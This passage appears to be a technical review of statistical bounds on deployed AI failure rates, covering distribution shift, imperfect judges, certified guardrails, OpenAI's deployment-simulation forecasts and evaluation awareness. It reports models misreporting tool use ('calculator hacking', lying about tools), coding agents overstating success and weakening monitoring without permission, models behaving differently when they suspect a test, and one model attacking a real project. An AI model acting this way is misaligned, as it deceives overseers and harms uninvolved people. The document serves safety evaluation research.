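The condition on W almost never holds for individual prompts, because most deployed prompts have a wording that no test would reproduce, which makes the ratio infinite. A tester can instead apply the condition to categories of prompts, assuming that within each category the model fails equally often on test prompts and deployed prompts. W is then the largest ratio of a category's share of use to its share of the test. If role-play requests are 1% of the test and 20% of use, W is at least 20. A tester who knew every category's share of use could redraw the test to match and bring W down to 1, but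 would still depend on the assumption of equal failure rates within categories.

Samples of prompts can show that W is large, but an upper bound on W is hard to get from them. Suppose a category makes up 1% of use and does not appear among 10,000 test prompts. By the rule of three, its share under Q is at most 0.03%, so W is at least 33, and the data don't rule out an infinite W.

Some differences between testing and deployment also don't show up in the prompts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into observable and unobservable parts and point out that established adjustments deal only with the observable part. For example, a tester might match the topics, languages and lengths of deployed prompts but be unable to measure how persistent the users are. Lin and colleagues derive worst-case bounds from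 the strength of the unobserved variables. Estimating that strength requires labeled results from the target distribution, which a tester doesn't have before release.

### A limit on the average ratio

A weaker assumption allows a few prompts to be far more common in use than in the test, provided that the ratio is moderate on average. The chi-square divergence measures this:

χ² = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x).

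Expanding the square shows that 1 + χ² = Σ P(x)²/Q(x), which is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over deployed prompts. If χ² is 9, deployed prompts are on average ten times as likely in use as in the test.

1. Write each term P(x)h(x) of the deployed rate as the product of P(x)/√Q(x) and √Q(x)·h(x).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the deployed rate is at most Σ P(x)²/Q(x) times Σ Q(x)h(x)².
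3. The left factor is 1 + χ². Since h(x) is at most 1, h(x)² is at most h(x), and the right factor is at most the tested rate. Therefore

deployed rate ≤ √((1 + χ²) × tested rate).

For χ² = 9 and 10,000 clean trials, the ceiling on the deployment failure rate is √(10 × 0.0002995), or 5.5%. Applying the same inequality to the difference between P and Q gives a slightly tighter bound of r + √(χ²·r(1 − r)), or 5.2%, where r is the ceiling on the tested rate.

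No formula that uses only χ² and r can give a tighter bound. Suppose the model always fails on one group of prompts and never on any others, and that group makes up 0.030% of the test but 5.2% of use. If all other prompts keep their relative proportions, χ² is 9, even though the harmful prompts are 174 times as common in use as in the test.

The square root makes this assumption expensive. Lowering the deployed ceiling by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many clean trials.

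Both bounds belong to a family based on the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and can give more or less emphasis to large probability ratios. One setting gives the chi-square bound, with its square root, and the limit of greatest emphasis gives the bound with W. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, used the divergence to bound the errors of combined prediction rules on an arbitrary target distribution.

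### Prompts that the test leaves out

If a fraction a of deployed prompts lies entirely outside the test, both W and χ² are infinite. The tester can still split deployment into two parts. The covered part contributes at most W times the tested rate, and the rest contributes at most a, even if the model fails on all of it:

deployed rate ≤ W × tested rate + a.

If 1% of deployment is untested and the rest matches the test exactly, 10,000 trials without a failure give a ceiling of 1.03% on the failure rate. The ceiling rises to 1.6% with W = 20 for the covered part, and to 6.5% in the chi-square case.

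| Assumption about P and Q | Deployed ceiling after 10,000 clean trials | Clean trials for a deployed ceiling of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q are the same | 0.030% | 2,995 |
| No prompt more than 20 times as common in use | 0.60% | 59,900 |
| χ² = 9 | 5.5% | 30 million |
| 1% of use untested, the rest the same | 1.03% | impossible |
| None | 100% | impossible |

More trials can't lower the ceiling below a, but a developer can lower it in other ways. Restricting the product to what the testers covered, for instance by capping conversation length or refusing untested file types, reduces a. Testing the missing part separately replaces a with a times the ceiling for that part.

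A tester with access to deployed traffic can also bound a. If reviewers check 3,000 random prompts from deployment and find that the test covers every one, a is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound has its own 5% chance of error, and it depends on what the reviewers count as covered.

### Whether red-team prompts are harder than ordinary use

Developers can argue more simply that the deployed failure rate should be no higher than the tested rate, because testers deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. An upper bound on the tested rate would then also hold for the deployed rate. This argument requires no value of W, but a test without failures doesn't support it, because the result doesn't show that the prompts were hard for this particular model.

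The assumption is often plausible for everyday traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of cases on a benchmark built around conversations that earlier models had handled poorly. A forecast based on roughly representative ChatGPT conversations put the rate in deployment at 0.07%, about 74 times lower. OpenAI warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average traffic.

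But how hard a prompt is depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that used a fixed set of attack prompts, written by models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. These prompts were almost certainly hard for the earlier models, but they could be much easier for a successor that was trained against similar attacks and is now more vulnerable to some other kind of prompt. OpenAI took half of the prompts in each evaluation from an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

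The assumption also fails if the test leaves out a whole type of failure. In some conversations about self-harm or violence, the danger becomes clear only when the messages are read together. OpenAI tests such conversations separately. A test made up of blunt single requests would look more hostile than these conversations but would miss the failures they cause.

Users also adapt after release. They repeat attacks that work, so the prompts that become more common are the ones on which the model fails. A jailbreak phrase too rare in the test to affect the result can become common once someone publishes it. If the phrase always works and appears in one deployed prompt in 1,000, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the deployed failure rate, more than three times the 0.030% ceiling.

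*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly attacks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the miss rate at about 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues simulated part of the attack traffic by sampling jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to users' votes, and they measured a detector's miss rate, not a model's failure rate. The results are still good evidence that a test set of attacks goes out of date within months.

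It helps to apply the assumption to ordinary and hostile prompts separately. Suppose that 1% of deployed prompts are attacks and that current attacks succeed 20% of the time. Even if the model never fails on ordinary prompts, these attacks produce a deployed failure rate of 0.2%, nearly seven times the ceiling from the clean test.

### How benchmarks compare with real queries

Kaur measured how similar the prompts in the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench are to 9,089 real queries, randomly sampled from users' first messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure used the words and word pairs in each prompt, and the other used a neural network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers.

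Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. The averages between benchmark prompts and real queries were less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so they do not give a consistent picture of deployment.

These figures show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which is unsurprising for lists of harmful requests. Any broad collection of queries will also have a low average similarity to a narrow one. An average similarity can't be converted into W, χ² or a, so a tester can't use the comparison to work out how much to raise a ceiling.

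The comparison leaves out real attack traffic, which matters most for severe harms. Kaur explains that a benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Harmful outputs that the judge misses

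These ceilings on the deployed rate also assume that the judge catches every harmful output. If it catches at least a fraction t of them, the rate of caught failures is at least t times the true rate, so the tester has to divide the ceiling by t.

Testers have to measure t, the fraction of harmful outputs the judge catches, on outputs they already know to be harmful, and they often have only a few. If a judge catches 19 of 20, the observed fraction is 95%, but the exact binomial lower bound on t is only 0.78 at 95% confidence. The ceiling for 10,000 clean trials then rises from 0.030% to 0.038%. Catching all 20 would give a lower bound of 0.86, and catching 190 of 200 would give 0.92.

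The known cases must also resemble the harmful outputs that the tested model would produce. A model that rarely fails provides few examples, so testers are likely to take them from a less safe model, whose failures may be more obvious. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads), shows that a detector's errors can change greatly with the type of text. One detector missed far more attacks in computer code, while its false-alarm rate stayed low. Another still caught attacks in code but raised many more false alarms on legal text. Neither problem was visible in a single overall score.

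### Harmless outputs that the judge flags

False alarms are a bigger problem than missed failures when harm is rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. In 10,000 trials the tester can expect one harmful output and about 100 false alarms. Treating all 101 flags as failures gives an upper bound of 1.2%, more than 100 times the true rate.

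Statisticians have a standard correction for such errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If s is the judge's false-alarm rate, the flagged rate f equals t·p + s(1 − p), where p is the true failure rate. Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in slightly different notation, gives

p = (f − s)/(t − s).

The correction works well when failures are common. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, applies it to a judge that flags too many runs. The method counts violations that software can verify and uses the judge only for the other runs. Suppose software confirms violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, for a total of 28%. If the judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 15% of clean runs, the corrected total is 16%. *ScopeBench* reports the uncorrected figures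 as its main result and the corrected ones only as a check on how much judge error could matter.

For rare failures, the correction needs an impractically precise estimate of s. If a tester measures s on 10,000 harmless outputs and finds 100 false alarms, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times the 0.01% failure rate the tester wants to detect. Reducing the margin to 0.01 points would take almost four million harmless outputs.

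Rechecking the flags takes much less work, because people need to read only the 101 flagged outputs. After they dismiss the false alarms, the exact binomial bound applies to the confirmed failures. With one confirmed failure and t = 0.78, the upper bound is 0.061%. Reviewers can also dismiss a real failure by mistake, so the tester should measure t for the whole process, including the review. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless outputs, so if a test of that size with such a judge is reported with no flags, people have cleared them.

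### Certifying with an imperfect judge

Several recent methods combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the raw rate from a judge is generally biased, and that a confidence interval must account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate a model's failure rate from the same two kinds of data.

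*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a certification test. The tester sets a maximum failure rate, α, and certifies the model only if the data reject the hypothesis that its failure rate is α or higher. A model that fails at exactly α has an expected flagged rate of s + (t − s)α, where t and s are estimated from the human labels. The test sets its threshold below this rate to allow for random error in both sets of labels.

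In their simulations, α was 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose t is 0.9, s is 0.1, and 25 of the 100 human-labeled outputs are harmful. A model at the limit would have 30% of its outputs flagged, and the formula lowers the threshold to 25%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 18.8%. A similar test using only the 100 human labels would require an observed rate below 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels help only a little. If the tester knew t and s exactly, a model with a true rate of about 24% could pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap".

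They also tested the method on two collections of toxic or hateful comments and on answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. It kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. It certified more of the acceptable models than human labels alone did when the judge was good, but not when the judge was poor. An existing method, prediction-powered inference, usually did even better, although it doesn't explain results in terms of the judge's errors.

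These results don't carry over to rare harms. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when judge labels improve on human labels alone. For rare failures, it roughly requires the judge's false-alarm rate to be lower than the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 10,000 harmless outputs. The human labels would also be uninformative about t, because a random sample of 100 outputs would contain no harmful ones 99% of the time.

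The 5% guarantee is also approximate. The theorem behind it allows an extra error that shrinks as the label sets grow, and Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare. They suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for such cases.

### Certified guardrail judges

A judge can also act as a guardrail, blocking dangerous inputs or outputs while the product is in use. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify the share of attacks that such a judge misses, 1 − t. They leave the language model unchanged and search for a system prompt that keeps this share below a target while letting through as many harmless cases as possible.

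One of the two methods, CPS, writes 20 candidate prompts using training data and then tests each on separate data. A candidate passes if its Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks missed is below the target. CPS divides the allowed error of 0.10 equally among the 20 candidates. Even with no misses, certifying a 10% target takes 51 attacks, and a 1% target would take 528.

The other method, CRISP, rewrites its prompts over 20 rounds based on earlier results. To keep the guarantee valid, it accesses the certification data only through a procedure that limits how much each answer reveals.

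Jawad and colleagues tried both methods with two judge models, two prompt-injection datasets and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS found a certifiable prompt in eight of these 12 settings and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on fresh test data. On one dataset, CRISP with GPT-5.4-mini missed 1% of attacks and passed 78% of harmless inputs at the 10% target. At the 30% target it missed 18% and passed 89%. Jawad and colleagues reported only a 30% target for two other tasks, which screened outputs for leaked or sensitive information.

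A tester needs a lower bound on the judge's detection rate, t. A certified miss rate of at most 10% gives t ≥ 0.9, and one of at most 30% gives t ≥ 0.7. The second would raise a ceiling of 0.030% to 0.043%. These miss rates are tolerable for a judge used in testing, but they are very high as limits on what gets past a guardrail in deployment, compared with a target of 1 in 10,000.

A developer also can't multiply the model's failure rate by the guardrail's miss rate to get the rate of successful attacks, unless the two fail independently. If a model fails on 5% of attacks and its guardrail misses 10%, the product is 0.5%. But if the guardrail misses the same attacks that defeat the model, all 5% could succeed.

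The certificate covers only attacks like those in the certification data. Jawad and colleagues note that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. As a separate check, they gave attackers up to 100 tries per example. A CRISP prompt certified at 10% missed at most 7% of these attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimizers missed up to 80%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment on one dataset.

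### Combining the factors

The corrections for the judge and for the shift in prompts apply one after the other:

deployed rate ≤ (W/t) × ceiling on caught failures + a.

Take a test of 10,000 prompts in which reviewers have cleared every flag.

| Step | Ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Caught failures on test prompts | 0.030% | 95% |
| All failures on test prompts, with t = 0.78 | 0.038% | 90% |
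| Deployed rate, with W = 20 | 0.76% | 90%, if W is correct |

The confidence falls to 90% because the ceiling on caught failures and the lower bound on t each have a 5% chance of being wrong. To keep 95% overall, the tester can allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the final ceiling to 0.98%. If 1% of deployment is untested, the ceiling rises by another percentage point.

A ceiling of 0.76% allows about 7,600 harmful outputs per million queries, compared with 300 for the original 0.030%. The tester would need about 760,000 clean trials to certify a deployed rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same judge and W = 20.

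Improving the judge would help much less than reducing W. A perfect judge would lower the ceiling from 0.76% to 0.60%, while halving W would lower it to 0.38%. The 90% confidence covers only the two quantities the tester measured. W = 20 is an assumption, and if the true ratio is 200, the ceiling is 7.6%. A tester can avoid assuming a value by drawing the test prompts at random from recent traffic. W then equals 1 for that traffic, but it may not equal 1 for what users send later.

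## Forecasts checked against deployed traffic

A tester can bring the test distribution Q close to the deployment distribution P by taking test prompts from real conversations. OpenAI does this with deployment simulation, which replays past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. After release, OpenAI measures the same rates in real traffic, so outsiders can see whether a ceiling computed before release would have held. For GPT-5.4, the KL ceiling would have been too low in eight of 20 categories of misbehavior, while a valid 95% bound should fail in about one at most.

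### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
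4. Have a judge label every answer for each listed category. The share of flagged answers is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, draw conversations with the new model and have the same judge label them with the same instructions.

Each trial is one answer. The method doesn't simulate the user's reaction, but simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

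The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive behavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the production results a day later. The results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but these forecasts came too late to inform a release decision. After seeing the results, the team found two errors in its analysis, and correcting them made the method look worse.

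### Directions and rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 answers, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

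The sample is small, and nine of the 13 cases are retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so couldn't predict a direction. Still, a random sample of ordinary traffic did at least as well as the challenging prompts. When smaller changes are included, it predicted 20 of 27 directions correctly, and the challenging prompts predicted 16. The method also had an advantage in predicting directions, because it simulates both the old and the new model, and an error that affects both equally cancels out.

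The second method assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation was closer than this method in 11 of the 20 GPT-5.4 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). The average depends mostly on common kinds of misbehavior. The simulation's biggest success was on "lying about tools", in which the model misreports or invents a tool's output. The rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 answers, close to the forecast of 198. A large error on "fabricated facts", in which the model presents claims as true despite reasoning that they are not, slightly outweighed this gain. That rate rose from 268 for GPT-5.2 to 322, but the forecast was 127.

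Williams and colleagues emphasize that the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. These categories are the most important to predict, but a developer can't identify them before release. Selecting them also favors the simulation, because the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories.

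The original forecasts from March 6 did not significantly beat either simpler method (p = 0.64 against assuming no change and 0.13 against the challenging prompts). With the improved simulation and corrected data, the p-value against the challenging prompts is 0.047. The method therefore looks useful for warning of changes, but there is little evidence yet that it estimates rates better than assuming no change.

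### The calculator-hacking miss

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0 would have been much closer.

The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. Williams and colleagues calculate it as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of flagged answers and n is the number of conversations, so the judge flagged about three answers. A tester can compute upper bounds on the failure rate from the same data.

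For the KL bound, let λ be the ceiling on the expected number of failures in 200,000 answers. For such low rates, it solves

λ − 3 − 3 ln(λ/3) = 2.996,

which gives λ = 9.43, or 4.7 per 100,000. The empirical Bernstein ceiling is

(3 + √(2 × 3 × 3.689) + 7 × 3.689/3) / 200,000 = 16.3/200,000,

or 8.2 per 100,000. The exact binomial ceiling is 3.9. The actual rate was 7.5 times the KL ceiling and 4.3 times the empirical Bernstein ceiling.

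Chance can't explain this. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the simulation should have produced about 70 cases, and the probability of three or fewer is below 1 in 10²⁵. Even with δ set to one in a billion, the KL upper bound would have been too low.

The table applies the same formulas to four other categories. All rates are per 100,000 answers, and the ceilings assume 200,000 simulated answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | KL ceiling | Empirical Bernstein ceiling | GPT-5.4 rate |
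|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 17 | 21 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 147 | 153 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 223 | 229 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 24 | 28 | 15.9 |

The KL ceiling was also too low for harassment, hate and claims of real-world experience, and slightly too low for extremism and sexual content. The production rates have sampling error too, so the two narrow failures may be due to chance. The empirical Bernstein ceiling did better only because it is looser, and it was still too low in six categories, one of them narrowly.

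### A test environment that differed from the product

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. This gave them three rates to compare:

- the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's old conversations
- the simulated rate when GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own deployment
- the actual rate in production.

The first two rates come from the same simulated environment, so any difference between them comes from the change in conversations. The last two cover the same period of use and can differ only because of the environment. If the simulated environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

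The prompts were nearly right, but the answers came from a different system, so this problem differs from a mismatch between P and Q. A deployed model works with tools, system instructions and other software, and any of these can change its failure rate. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed.

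A developer can look for such errors before release by simulating the current model, whose production rates are already known. In the published figures, 37.6 per 100,000 simulated GPT-5.2 answers contained harassment, compared with 56.0 in production, so the simulated rate was too low by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same factor gives 54, which is closer to the actual 63.4. This correction works only if the environment affects both models equally, and it can't be used for a new kind of misbehavior.

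The change in conversations mattered less, but these releases did not greatly change what users could do with the model. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large jump in abilities. In the typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed its system instructions during that time. Test prompts taken from the most recent conversations would probably have worked better than those from the longer period the study used.

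Simulation is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. Giving an unreleased model real tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. A GPT-5.4 judge compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked this access, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

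### Failures below the detection threshold

OpenAI also predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The audit of production conversations found none. The threshold comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three, but with stricter requirements.

With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a threshold of 0.0004% for seeing at least one case. But Williams and colleagues assumed that auditors would need ten cases to recognize a new type reliably. A 95% chance of at least ten cases requires an expected count of 15.7. They also allowed for up to ten new types and split the 5% error probability among them, which raises the required expected count for each type to 20. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 0.00286%.

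The prediction also relies on the audit detecting every type that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was unusually common.

The 0.003% threshold applies to traffic after release. For a simulation with 200,000 answers, the same requirements give a threshold of 20/200,000, or 0.01%, so a new type of failure that occurs once in 20,000 answers could easily go unrecognized until the model is in use. For failure types already on the list, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, there is a 37% chance that 200,000 answers contain no cases.

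A rate of 0.00286% still means 28,600 failures in a billion answers. That may be acceptable for annoying habits such as calculator hacking, but harms below the threshold are most likely to matter when they are catastrophic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. It would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations, but a simulation of one million would miss it 90% of the time. Lowering the KL ceiling to that rate would take about 30 million simulated conversations without a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more often and correcting for it afterward, but a valid ceiling would then need a known limit on the correction weights, as in importance sampling.

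### Traffic that the study left out

The main study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees, the coding tool Codex, API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

An upper bound for all use would have to add the excluded share of traffic. Some excluded conversations may also be riskier than average, because people who want help with a crime have a reason to choose a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing.

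Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal this problem, because OpenAI applies the same filters to the production data. It can't reveal what a judge misses either. If the judge misses half of all harassment in both the simulation and production, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

Coding sessions give some idea of how much rates can vary in the excluded traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a model judge to look for severe misbehavior in 8,600 real sessions. In a public collection, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. In sessions from Transluce, Zhang's organization, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. These are rates per session, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's rates per answer. But the 18-fold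 difference in overstated success shows that a ceiling from one group of programmers may not hold for another. The two groups may also have used different models.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether the public WildChat collection could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which volunteers shared in return for free access to older OpenAI models.

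Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with production rates in 19 categories. The main study, which covered three of the models, reported an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. That error is surprisingly small for conversations two to three years old. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in production. But the errors varied widely, and a margin that covered 95% of the forecasts would have to allow for a factor of about 11.

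Sheahan and Carroll link six of the categories to agents and tools, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and fabricated facts. They report errors in these six about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extremely large errors probably account for this figure, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. WildChat is still a poor guide to how agents behave, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

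A model's private reasoning helps a judge recognize deception, but outsiders usually can't read it either. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty.

With 100,000 conversations, the plain rule of three gives a detection limit of 0.003%, which happens to match the threshold in the main study. Here the limit means only that, if the true rate is 0.003%, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

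### Models that suspect a test

Even with identical prompts and a perfect copy of the product, a model may behave differently if it classifies the interaction as a test, and comparing P with Q cannot correct for that.

In a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what the model does. In a worst case, though, a model would suspect a test in 96% of trials but never in deployment, and would never fail when it suspected one. Only 4% of trials could then reveal a failure, so the ceiling on its failure rate in deployment after 10,000 clean trials would rise from 0.030% to 0.75%.

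Experiments on how suspicion of being tested affects behavior have given mixed results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task designed to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

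Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant effect from telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation. Telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, whose direction reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. All six models in the study behaved less safely in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so an upper bound on the failure rate from those tests would probably have been too high for real use.

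A model can also behave more dangerously in a test because it suspects the situation isn't real. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, targeting people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons this way. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could do the same in deployment.

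Developers therefore need to measure both the size and the direction of evaluation awareness's effect. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, as judged from the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, a tester can't tell whether to raise or lower an upper bound on the failure rate.

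Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem by giving the model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues compared real and simulated GPT-5.2 conversations with six groups of traditional tests.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
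| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, made the traditional tests recognizable as tests. These results are the best evidence that replayed conversations can keep a model's behavior close to normal. But they come from ordinary chats with GPT-5.2, and a more capable model using simulated tools might notice differences that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 missed.
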